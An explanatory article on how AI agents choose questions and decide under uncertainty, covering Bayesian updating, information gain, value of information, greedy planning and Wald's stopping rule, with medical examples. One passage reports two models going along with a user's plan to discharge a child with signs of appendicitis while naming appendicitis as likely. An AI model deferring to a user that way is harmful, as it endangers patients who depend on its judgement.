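# Strategic information-seeking by AI agents: choosing questions and deciding under uncertainty

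## What is strategic information-seeking?

Strategic information-seeking means choosing what to find out to inform a decision, and judging when there is enough information to make it. Doctors do it when they take a patient's history, and scientists do it when they pick the next experiment. Statisticians have studied the mathematics since the 1950s. The question of whether AI systems can do it is newer, and most published experiments date from 2024 or later.

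Suppose a patient writes only "I am tired" to a medical assistant. *Approach to Fatigue in Primary Care* (Elbaroumi, 2026) lists possible causes ranging from stress, poor sleep and common medicines to depression, anaemia, thyroid disease, heart failure and cancer. The assistant cannot tell from the message which of these apply.

One kind of assistant answers at once, recommending regular sleep and more exercise and listing some warning signs to watch for. This advice wouldn't harm most patients, but it would harm some, such as those with chronic fatigue syndrome, because exertion makes their symptoms worse.

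Another kind runs through a fixed checklist. It asks every patient about duration, sleep, mood, medicines, alcohol, weight and fever, then orders the same blood tests for all. This is much safer, and Elbaroumi has good reason to recommend a common first round of tests. But the questions do not change with the patient's answers. Someone who started a sedating antihistamine the week before the tiredness began must still answer questions about fever, and someone who is losing weight without trying must answer questions about sleep before weight comes up.

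A third assistant chooses each question based on the previous answer. It asks how long the tiredness has lasted. "Since Tuesday, with a sore throat" suggests a passing infection, and a question or two about danger signs may be enough. "Three months, and getting worse" makes a passing infection unlikely, so the assistant asks about weight loss and night sweats. If the patient reports either, it stops asking about lifestyle and arranges urgent tests.

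AI assistants sometimes give advice before asking for the information they need. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT user who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The reply, from July 2026, began with fluids and bland food, went on to emergency signs, and ended with four questions. Only the third touched on existing illnesses. In the scenario, the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which makes a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood a real possibility. A sick person might never read as far as the questions. The paper also tests three current models on four scripted cases. The first reply contained home-care advice in 9 of 12 runs, and in 0 of 12 when the models were given a short instruction to ask first. Because the cases were hand-picked and each model ran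 only once on each, the results show that the behaviour exists and can change, but give little evidence of how common it is.

### Askers, answerers and beliefs

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Chat assistants are language models trained further to give helpful replies. An *agent* is a program that pursues a goal over several steps and gets the result of each step before taking the next. Agents now usually contain a language model.

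The *asker* is the agent, human or AI, that chooses the questions and makes the final decision. The *answerer* is whatever replies, such as a patient, a database or an experiment. In the chemist's case, the question is the experimental set-up and the answer is the measurement. In tests of AI askers, the answerer is often a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part of a patient or customer. A written script supplies the decisive facts on schedule, whether or not the asker thought to ask for them, so in some runs Hua and colleagues used a simulated patient that replied only to what the model had asked. However, simulated users may give away the answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 reply on behalf of users who each wanted a particular answer, and discarded any reply that contained it.

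The *hypothesis space* is the set of possibilities that the asker is trying to tell apart. The asker's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to them, called the *prior* before an answer arrives and the *posterior* afterwards. To get the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed answer if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

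Real figures exist for the tired patient. Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues (2016), in *The differential diagnosis of tiredness*, pooled studies from general practice and found depression in 18.5% of patients who complained of tiredness and anaemia in 2.8%. To keep the arithmetic small, set aside the patients who have neither, and assume that nobody has both. The prior is then 87% for depression and 13% for anaemia. The asker wants to know whether the patient gets out of breath on the stairs. Suppose that 60% of anaemic patients would say yes, against 20% of depressed ones (these two figures are invented for the example). If the patient says yes,

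$$P(\text{anaemia}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{0.60\times 0.13}{0.60\times 0.13+0.20\times 0.87}\approx 0.31$$

The probability of anaemia has more than doubled, though depression is still more likely. A "no" would have lowered the probability of anaemia to about 7%. Either way, the updated probability becomes the prior for the next question.

People misunderstand questions and misremember, and the rule can allow for that. If one reply in ten is wrong, the same "yes" raises the probability of anaemia only to about 25%. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) use this kind of correction in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, a study of people and models playing a version of the board game Battleship. When an answer conflicts with a hypothesis, their calculation lowers the hypothesis's probability without ruling it out, because the answer may be wrong.

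### The loop of asking and updating

Put together, these pieces make a loop:

1. Form hypotheses about what might be true.
2. Propose some questions whose answers would differ from one hypothesis to another.
3. Choose one of them, for example the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the average drop in uncertainty that the asker expects from the answer.
4. Update the belief on the answer.
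5. Ask again, or act.

A chat model does not have to work this way. It can write a plausible question without comparing any hypotheses. The loop is a standard for judging whoever asks the questions, and some researchers also build it in software around a model.

An agent can act without giving a final answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests how models choose between deciding, asking, and passing the case on when clinical evidence is incomplete. An agent can also give a patient advice while asking for more information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests how chatbots advise patients on the level of care they need. When a complaint is vague, the benchmark counts a few targeted questions with brief safety precautions as the right reply.

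How long the loop should run depends on the answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, use an animal-guessing game to show this. The asker knows only that the animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. This is an *underspecified problem*: the facts given at the start do not determine the answer. Three questions, about gills, eggs and feathers, will separate all four animals. But if the first question is about gills and the answer is yes, the animal is the shark and the other two questions are a waste. The turtle is the slow case, since the asker reaches it only by ruling out the other three. (Huang and colleagues name the penguin as the animal that needs three questions, but feathers alone would give it away.)

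### Where the loop can fail

An agent has to notice that facts are missing, ask for the right ones, interpret the replies, stop at a sensible point and then decide well. It can have some of these skills without the others.

Whether a model notices that it needs more information seems to depend heavily on how alarming the case sounds. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) borrows the medical term *premature closure* for committing to a conclusion before the information supports it. The study gave five models health questions that physicians had judged to need more context. Depending on the model, 73% to 96% of questions with no obvious sign of danger were answered too soon, compared with 5% to 36% of those that sounded urgent. Hua and colleagues saw the same contrast on a small scale. All three models they tested responded to "chest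 hurt" with warnings and questions, but a sore leg that might have been a blood clot drew advice for a pulled muscle.

Noticing a gap in information is also much easier than knowing how to fill it. The models that Huang and colleagues tested on logic problems almost never mistook an underspecified problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how many facts they lacked. Even when the researchers told them how many were missing, the models often picked the wrong ones.

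A good question helps only if the asker can use the reply. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue from a game of Twenty Questions, some identified the hidden object far more reliably than others. Patients' replies are messier than a yes or a no, and in *AIPatient Arena* (2026), where models interview simulated patients built from health records, the models often failed to follow up on unclear replies.

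An agent can stop seeking information too late as well as too early. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for each extra turn, K2-Think V2 worked out what the user meant relatively often but received a strongly negative score because it took so many turns.

An agent can make a bad decision even when it has all the facts and further questions wouldn't help. Handler and colleagues describe a request about a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis. The user tells the model to write discharge notes with antibiotics and a check-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, and in some replies they did so while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

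A single score for right answers mixes all of this and also rewards luck. MediQ is a medical test from 2024 in which the model may ask for more information about the patient. Huang and colleagues found that a mid-sized model got roughly 60% to 70% of its cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. They therefore also report *final sufficiency*, meaning whether the facts an asker gathered determine the answer, whatever answer it gave.

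### Passive and strategic gathering

Most tests of AI reasoning supply every fact needed for the solution. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, call solving such problems passive reasoning. They use the term active reasoning for cases where the AI starts with partial information and must obtain the rest, as a travel agent must ask about a client's budget and free dates before planning a trip.

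For information-gathering, a slightly different distinction is useful. Gathering is *passive* when what the asker learns next does not depend on what it currently believes. The facts may all arrive at the start, or in an order somebody else has set. Gathering is *strategic* when the asker picks each question based on its current belief and the decision it has to make. The checklist is passive by this definition, even though it consists of questions, because its author chose them before the patient said anything. A good checklist can still be useful because it reflects the judgement of people who have seen thousands of cases, and an asker that improvises badly may do worse than one that follows it. How much strategic gathering improves on passive gathering, if at all, therefore has to be measured.

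### What makes a setting high-stakes

In Twenty Questions, a player loses one turn by asking a poor question but loses the game by guessing wrong. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines a high-stakes decision as one with a large possible loss and a high cost of reversing it. Operating on a patient and sending home a child with appendicitis both fit this definition.

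Asking questions also uses resources and can cause harm. A question about sleep takes a few seconds of a patient's time, whereas a biopsy takes money and time and carries some risk of injury. Even a cheap blood test can do harm when the patient is probably well, since Elbaroumi warns that a false positive leads to more tests and more worry. Huang and colleagues list treating all questions as equally burdensome among the limits of their own work.

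Stakes also change which question should come first. Stadje and colleagues estimated that 0.6% of tired patients have cancer, far fewer than have depression. Likelihood alone would give an agent little reason to ask about cancer, but the harm of missing it justifies asking about weight loss early, because the question is easy to ask and the answer could change what happens next.

People are not reliably good at this either. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an experiment on risky managerial decisions in which only 22% of participants sought any information about probabilities.

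### Why chat models might be poor askers

Training is usually the suspected cause. Grand and colleagues note that developers typically optimize language models to answer users' queries. Gabriel Grand says of the models that it is "less clear whether they learn to ask good questions for themselves" in *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026), an account of the work from MIT's computer science department (EECS).

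Zhang and colleagues speculate that training may teach models to guess rather than ask. Much training relies on people who compare two possible replies and mark the better one. They see only the next reply, not the conversation that would have followed, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question that would have led to the right answer two turns later. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests penalize admitting uncertainty, so models score better by guessing. Their subject is false statements, but the reasoning plausibly also applies to models that guess when they could ask.

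Records of real use partly support this. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that when people brought their own health questions to an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90.1% of its first replies contained no question. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in chat logs from older OpenAI models, the models asked for clarification in 2% of turns and their users in 6%. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because human assistants in a separate set of dialogues also asked for clarification in about 2% of turns. The gap in follow-up questions is stronger evidence, since users asked nearly 16 times as many as the models did but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

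The training explanation is still a hypothesis. A direct test would be to change what training rewards and see whether models ask better questions. Telling models to ask questions does not reliably solve the problem, which suggests that they lack more than the habit of asking. Hua and colleagues' instruction led models to ask questions before giving advice, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* reports that telling models to ask follow-up questions on MediQ made their diagnoses worse.

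## How is the worth of a question measured?

An agent can rank possible questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce its uncertainty, or by the value of information, which is how much an answer should improve its decision. Both measures often rank the same question highest, but their rankings can differ greatly when several possibilities call for the same action, which is common in medicine.

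### Uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. The engineer Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948. For hypotheses with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely animals have two bits, and an asker who is certain has none. The tired patient from the previous section had an 87% probability of depression and a 13% probability of anaemia, which comes to 0.56 bits. That is less than a coin toss, because the asker already has a good guess.

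In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by the entropy it removes on average. This is the expected information gain (EIG). If $\theta$ is the unknown hypothesis and $y$ the answer to question $x$,

$$\text{EIG}(x)=H(\theta)-\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,H(\theta\mid y)$$

About 25% of these patients would say yes when asked whether they get out of breath on the stairs. A "yes" raises the probability of anaemia to 31% and the entropy to 0.89 bits, so the asker is less sure than before. A "no" lowers the entropy to 0.36 bits. Weighted by how often each answer comes up, the entropy afterwards averages 0.50 bits, so the expected information gain is only 0.06 bits. Although a single answer can increase uncertainty, the average entropy after asking can't be higher than the entropy before if the asker follows Bayes' rule.

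The same quantity can be written the other way round, starting from the answer:

$$\text{EIG}(x)=H(y)-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,H(y\mid\theta)$$

This is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the asker knew which hypothesis was true. For breathlessness it is 0.81 minus 0.75, which is again 0.06. The reply is hard to predict mostly because patients with the same illness differ from one another, and that variation reveals little about which illness a patient has.

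Writing the formula this way exposes questions whose answers are merely unpredictable. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with invented figures for a game of Twenty Questions about a famous man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and only 0.17 bits would remain if the asker knew who the man was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but knowing that the man is Barack Obama, for example, would hardly help anyone predict it. The remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits, so the gain is only 0.01. An asker that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would see little difference between the two.

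### When the answer may be wrong

In some games the hypothesis settles the true answer completely. A ship in Battleship either touches the top row or it does not. The only remaining uncertainty then comes from the answerer's mistakes. Let $p$ be the asker's probability that the true answer is yes, and let the answerer give the wrong reply with probability $e$. Grand and colleagues use the formula

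$$\text{EIG}=H\big(e+(1-2e)\,p\big)-H(e)$$

where $H(p)$ now means the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $p$. The expression in the large brackets is the probability of *hearing* "yes", including the times when it is a mistake. Subtracting $H(e)$ removes the part of the uncertainty that comes from the mistakes themselves.

Suppose one reply in ten is wrong, so that $e=0.1$ and $H(e)=0.469$. If a question splits the possibilities evenly ($p=0.5$), the asker hears "yes" half the time and gains $1-0.469=0.531$ bits, compared with 1 bit if there were no errors. A 10% error rate removes nearly half the information because the asker cannot tell which replies are wrong. With a lopsided question ($p=0.2$), the asker hears "yes" 26% of the time and gains about 0.36 bits, compared with 0.72 without errors. At $e=0.5$, the replies are no better than coin tosses, so the asker learns nothing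 from any question.

The formula assumes that false yeses and false noes are equally likely. That may not be true of patients, since someone who has forgotten a medicine will wrongly say "no", but few people say "yes" to one they never took. In that case, the asker needs a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, but the general formulas still apply.

### What an answer is worth to the decision

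Bits measure how much the asker learns, regardless of the subject. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961, and Ronald Howard in 1966, developed a measure based instead on the decision the asker faces. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to language-model agents that must choose between asking a user a question and proceeding with the task.

The asker first needs a *utility* $U(\theta,a)$, a score for taking action $a$ when hypothesis $\theta$ is true. Given a belief $b$, the best it can do without asking is

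$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

For each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$, it works out the posterior belief $b_y$ and the best action under that belief. The *value of information* is the average improvement:

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)-V(b)$$

Dong and colleagues then subtract the cost of the question. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

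An example with three illnesses shows how far this can differ from information gain. Illnesses A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B share one treatment, and C needs another. The right treatment scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. An agent that must act without asking anything gives the treatment for A and B and scores 0.8 on average.

| Question | Information gain | Average score after asking | Value of information |
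|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 1 bit | 0.8 | 0 |
| Is it B? | 0.88 bits | 0.8 | 0 |
| Is it C? | 0.72 bits | 1.0 | 0.2 |

"Is it A?" splits the possibilities evenly, so it gains as much information as a yes/no question can. But the answer doesn't affect the decision, because even if it is no, B is still more likely than C and the patient gets the same treatment as before. "Is it C?" is the most useful of the three questions because it separates the patients who need different treatments, yet it ranks last by information gain.

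Value of information is in the same units as the outcome, so the asker can compare it directly with the cost of asking. If each question costs 0.05 on that scale, asking about C has a net gain of 0.15 and asking about A has a net loss of 0.05. The figure of 0.72 bits is not enough to determine whether a biopsy is worth its risk.

Value of information also changes with the stakes. Suppose a patient with C who gets the wrong treatment now scores −9, because the illness is dangerous. Without asking, the best policy is to treat everybody for C, which scores 0.2 on average. Asking about C still raises the score to 1, so the question's value rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while its information gain stays the same. Dong and colleagues make this their main objection to agents that ask whenever their uncertainty passes a fixed level. In their tests, correctly guessing an animal is worth 1 point and correctly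 diagnosing a patient is worth 10, so the same amount of doubt can justify more questions about the patient.

The calculation can be wrong if it leaves out a consequence. For example, if A were contagious and B were not, the answer to "Is it A?" would affect whether the patient should stay at home, so the zero in the table would be wrong.

### Can free information do harm?

None of the values in the table is negative. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general for an ideal reasoner, one who updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Free information never lowers the expected utility of such a reasoner's decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, and the three illnesses are enough to follow it. With the original scores, each answer to "Is it C?" contributes the following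 to the average score under each treatment:

| Answer | Treat for A or B | Treat for C |
|---|---|---|
| It is C | 0 | 0.2 |
| It is not C | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that acts without asking must choose one column for both rows, which gives 0.8 or 0.2. An agent that knows the answer can choose the better entry in each row, which gives 1. Choosing row by row can never do worse, since the agent can still choose the same column every time. The two methods give equal results when one action is best whatever the answer, as with "Is it A?".

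Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if a probability based on less can be perfectly correct relative to that evidence. Torsell traces a closely related argument to an earlier paper, published in 1931 by Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also already proved a similar result in a note he left unpublished.

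Good's theorem applies to real askers only under certain conditions, though. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The most obvious condition is that getting the information uses no resources, but even a quick question takes somebody's time. Asking must also leave the facts unchanged. A buyer who asks whether a house has had other offers, for example, shows interest and may face a higher price as a result.

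Wrong beliefs are a more serious problem, because the theorem concerns what the asker expects by its own probabilities. Suppose a free test for C gives the wrong result three times in ten, but the asker believes it is perfect. By following the test, the asker treats 70% of patients correctly, while ignoring it and treating everyone for A or B would have been right for 80%. An asker who knew the error rate would have done no worse with the test than without it, since the probability of C after a positive result is only 37%, so the treatment would not have changed.

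Good's reasoner also works out the correct posterior and the best action for every answer, instantly and without error. Language models fall short of this. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted answers it had already received, and that the problem grew worse as the conversation got longer. A model that makes such errors can decide worse after asking a question than if it had not asked, which may help to explain why the instruction to ask follow-up questions backfired on MediQ.

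### What people treat as useful

People often want information that could not change what they do. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, described to participants a patient with an 80% probability of a made-up disease called globoma. Otherwise she had either popitis or flapemia, and each of the three diseases needed its own treatment. A scan would always be positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma. Many participants wanted the scan, even at a cost. But if popitis and flapemia are equally likely, the probability of globoma is still 80% after either result, so the scan has no value for the decision because the doctor treats globoma regardless.

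The scan provides 0.2 bits of information, because a positive result rules out flapemia and a negative result rules out popitis. So the participants may have been judging it by a different standard rather than judging it badly.

Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, examined that possibility by comparing several measures that psychologists had used. Besides information gain, they included:

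- *probability gain*, the rise in the chance of guessing the right hypothesis, which is the value of information when every right guess scores the same and every wrong guess scores the same;
- *impact*, the average amount by which the probabilities move, up or down;
- *diagnosticity*, which compares how probable an answer is under one hypothesis with how probable it is under the other, and takes the larger ratio.

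In another of the 1988 experiments, participants rated ten tests from 0 (worthless) to 100, assuming the doctor could run only one before treating. The three possible diseases had probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. The two tests that could change the choice of treatment got average ratings of 61 and 75. Six others could not change it but still got ratings between 25 and 48. Baron and colleagues called valuing such tests *information bias*. Nelson calculated that each of the six carried between 0.12 and 0.35 bits of information, and argued that the bias would largely disappear if information gain were the proper standard.

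The ratings do not fit that defence very well. Participants gave the last two tests 21 and 9, even though their results did not depend on the disease and so carried no information on any measure. The six disputed tests form three mirror-image pairs, in which a positive result on one test means the same as a negative result on the other. Relabelling the results does not change information gain, probability gain or impact, yet participants rated the tests in one pair 48 and 26, and in another 40 and 25. In each pair they preferred the test that came out positive more often, so they apparently valued the prospect of a positive result as well as information.

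Nelson also ran a new experiment, designed so that the measures would rank questions differently. Students ranked four questions by how useful they would be for identifying a creature from an imaginary planet where half the inhabitants were "gloms" and half were "fizos". Of the 148 students whose rankings Nelson could use, 32% put the questions in exactly the order of information gain, 27% in the order of probability gain (which in this experiment was also the order of impact), and none in the order of diagnosticity.

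Diagnosticity is a poor measure of a question's worth because it gives an infinite score to any question that has some chance, however small, of ruling out a hypothesis. Nelson recorded the features of about 500 passers-by on a university campus and asked which feature would best help someone guess a person's sex. None of the men wore a skirt or dress, so asking about skirts had infinite diagnosticity. But hardly any women wore one either, so the question led to a correct guess only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for asking about hair length.

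The 2005 experiment did little to settle whether information gain or probability gain better describes how people choose questions. In a follow-up, *Experience Matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) concluded that probability gain does.

The two measures can disagree even when every hypothesis calls for a different action. In one of Nelson's cases, 70% of the creatures are gloms and the rest are fizos. Among gloms, 57% wear a hula hoop, and no fizos do, so a hoop proves that the creature is a glom. Without a hoop the odds are even, and "glom" is still as good a guess as "fizo". Tea drinking is common in both groups, at 95% of gloms and 56% of fizos, so neither answer is conclusive, but a creature that does not drink tea is probably a fizo, which changes the guess. The hoop question provides more information (0.28 bits, compared with 0.16), but only the tea question raises the chance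 of a correct guess, by ten percentage points.

### Choosing between the measures

Lindley intended his measure for experiments where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Such experiments are still the strongest case for measuring a question's worth in bits. A chemist who measures the properties of a new compound cannot list the decisions others will later base on the results, and so has no scores to put into the value formula. Information gain requires only the hypotheses and the probabilities of the answers. Statisticians have not settled on one measure, and Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that there is no universal agreement on what counts as a valid one.

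The statistician Morris DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* argues that the two approaches are also more closely related than they look. Suppose the asker's decision is to announce a probability for each hypothesis, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. The value of information then equals the expected information gain in bits. An asker whose only task is to report accurate probabilities should therefore choose questions by their expected information gain.

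A doctor usually has to choose a treatment. When the possible actions and their consequences are known, the value of information is the better measure, because it favors questions that could change the choice and can be weighed against the burden of asking. However, someone has to score the outcomes, and people may disagree about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. A language model that estimates the probabilities itself can also get them wrong, whichever measure it uses.

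Another weakness of value of information is that it can be zero for every available question when the asker looks only one question ahead. Two tests from the 1988 experiment show how this can mislead. The first is positive in half of the patients with the most common disease and in nobody else. The second is positive in half of those same patients, in everyone with the second disease and in nobody with the third. Neither test alone can change the treatment, so each has a value of zero. But if the doctor can run both, and the results are independent for patients with the same disease, a negative result on the first and a positive result on the second make the second disease the most likely. Running both tests therefore raises the chance of giving the right treatment from 64% to 72%. An asker that measured worth in bits would have valued the first test at 0.26 bits and the second at 0.35 before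 running either.

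## How should an agent plan a series of questions, and when should it stop?

A *greedy* agent picks the question that looks best one step ahead, without planning later ones. This is quick to compute, but it undervalues questions that are useful only in combination, such as the pair of medical tests at the end of the previous section. Scoring questions by how many bits of information they are expected to yield solves the problem for that pair, but in other cases no single question is expected to yield any, so a greedy agent has no reason to begin.

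### Two coins under cups

Someone tosses two fair coins and hides each under a cup. An agent has to say whether the coins show different faces, and it scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It can look under either cup, but each look lowers its score by 0.05.

At the start there is a 50% chance that the coins differ. If the agent looks under one cup and sees heads, the coins differ only if the other shows tails, which also has a 50% chance. One look therefore provides no information about whether the coins differ, whichever cup the agent picks. Both looks together provide one bit, which is enough to answer the question. A greedy agent calculates that one look would lower its score by 0.05 and bring no benefit, so it guesses at once and scores 0.5 on average. An agent that plans both looks scores 0.9.

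Greedy choice can also start a series with the wrong question. Suppose a witness saw both coins and reports whether they differ, with 70% accuracy. The agent may now consult any two of three sources without penalty: the witness, the first cup and the second cup. A greedy agent starts with the witness, because the report provides 0.12 bits of information and a look under one cup provides none. After the report, a look under one cup still adds nothing, so the agent is right 70% of the time. Looking under both cups would have made it right every time.

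Planning two steps ahead solves this puzzle but not larger versions of it. If there are ten coins and the agent must say whether the number of heads is even, it learns nothing about the answer until it has looked at all ten.

### Why planning the whole series is hard

An agent can find the best series of questions by working backwards. It works out the best decision for every complete set of answers, then the best last question for every set with one answer missing, and so on back to the start. This becomes impractical with many questions because there are too many sets to work through. Each yes/no question is either unasked, answered yes or answered no, so 20 questions allow up to $3^{20}$ sets, or about 3.5 billion, and 40 questions allow up to about 12 billion billion.

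Cleverer methods avoid some of this work, but probably not enough of it. *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) studies a standard form of the problem: given a list of items and a list of yes/no tests, find the branching plan that identifies an unknown item with the fewest tests on average. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) proves that this problem is NP-complete. No known method for any NP-complete problem stays fast on every case as the problem grows, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

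That problem is still simpler than most real ones, because its tests are always accurate and testing doesn't change the facts. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes an agent that can't directly see the state of its world. Each action may change the state, brings a reward or penalty, and produces an observation that gives some evidence about the state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent uses its belief about the state to choose actions with the highest expected total reward.

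Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. They also showed that an agent most likely could not follow the best plan efficiently even after unlimited computation beforehand. Grand and colleagues cite this result to explain why their Battleship agent looks only one step ahead when deciding whether to ask or shoot.

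Both results concern the hardest cases. A doctor choosing among four tests can compare every plan, and some larger problems are structured so that greedy choice works nearly as well as planning.

### When greedy choice is good enough

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified one such structure. Write $\Delta(q\mid h)$ for the average improvement that an agent expects from question $q$ after a history $h$ of questions and answers. A problem is *adaptive submodular* if

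$$\Delta(q\mid h)\ \ge\ \Delta(q\mid h')$$

whenever $h'$ contains everything in $h$ plus some further answers. This is a condition of diminishing returns: a question never becomes more useful because the agent has learned something else. If it holds, and no question is ever expected to make things worse, a greedy agent with $k$ questions achieves on average at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan achieves with $k$ questions.

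To see why, suppose the greedy agent has asked a few questions and is still some distance short of the best plan's result. Under diminishing returns, following the best plan, which has only $k$ questions, from this point would still close the gap, so some available question must close at least $1/k$ of it on average. The greedy agent picks a question at least that good, so after $k$ rounds the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original, which is always below 37%.

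The guarantee weakens gradually when the agent doesn't always pick the most useful next question. If each question it picks is at least half as useful as the best one available, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%. This matters for language models, which can only estimate how useful a question is. Extra questions strengthen the guarantee. A greedy agent that asks twice as many questions as the best plan gets at least 86% of that plan's result.

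The two coins violate the condition because the value of looking at the second coin rises from zero to a full bit once the agent has seen the first. The guarantee therefore does not apply. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of clues jointly encode a location, and prove under standard assumptions that no efficient method can come close to the best plan on all of them.

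Sometimes a different target solves the problem. If the agent tries to learn the faces of both coins, there are four possibilities. The first look rules out two and the second rules out one, so the returns diminish and greedy choice works. Golovin and Krause prove that this holds in general for ruling out hypotheses when answers contain no errors. However, a substitute target can waste questions. If there are a hundred coins and only two matter, an agent trying to learn every face has no reason to start with those two.

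Even when the agent must identify the exact item, the known guarantees are loose. Adler and Heeringa proved that the greedy strategy, which always chooses the most even split, takes at most $\ln(n)+1$ times as many questions on average as the best plan for $n$ items. For 100 animals that factor is 5.6, so if the best plan averaged seven questions, the theorem would guarantee only that the greedy one averages no more than about 39. The greedy strategy may do much better in practice.

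### Wald's stopping rule

The agent must also decide when to stop asking questions. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for this during the Second World War, for testing military equipment. His *sequential probability ratio test* applies when an agent must decide between two hypotheses and can keep making the same kind of observation. After each observation, the agent divides the probability of all its observations so far under the first hypothesis by their probability under the second. It stops when this ratio passes an upper or a lower limit, and otherwise observes again. If the agent tolerates a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly accepting the first hypothesis and $\beta$ of wrongly accepting the second, the limits are approximately $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.

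Suppose an agent asks one person after another the same yes/no question. Each person is right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Every "yes" multiplies the likelihood ratio by 9, and every "no" divides it by 9. If the agent tolerates a 5% error rate in each direction, it can stop when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. Starting from 1, one "yes" raises the ratio only to 9, but two raise it to 81. The agent should therefore stop as soon as one answer leads by two.

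The first two people agree 82% of the time, so the agent usually stops there. On average it asks 2.4 people and is wrong 1.2% of the time. An agent that always asked three people and followed the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, despite asking more people on average. An agent that asked a fixed number of people would need to ask five to match the sequential agent's accuracy. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

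The proof does not cover the case where neither hypothesis is quite true. The average number of observations can then exceed the number used by a fixed-size test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. If the people in the example were all guessing, the agent would need to ask four of them on average. It would also be overconfident if their mistakes were not independent, for example because they had all read the same false report.

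### Weighing the gain against the cost

Wald's limits depend on error rates that somebody has to choose. Under the cost rule from the previous section, an agent asks only while some question's value of information exceeds its cost. This rule doesn't require anyone to choose error rates because it uses the stakes of the decision instead.

Dong and colleagues give an example comparing this value rule with a confidence rule, which stops once the model's stated confidence reaches 90%. The penalty per question was 0.05 in both a medical case and a lower-stakes animal-guessing game. In the medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value rule continued to the thirteenth question and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In the game, the value rule stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, although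 the model was only 55% confident. The confidence rule needed seventeen questions to reach the same answer.

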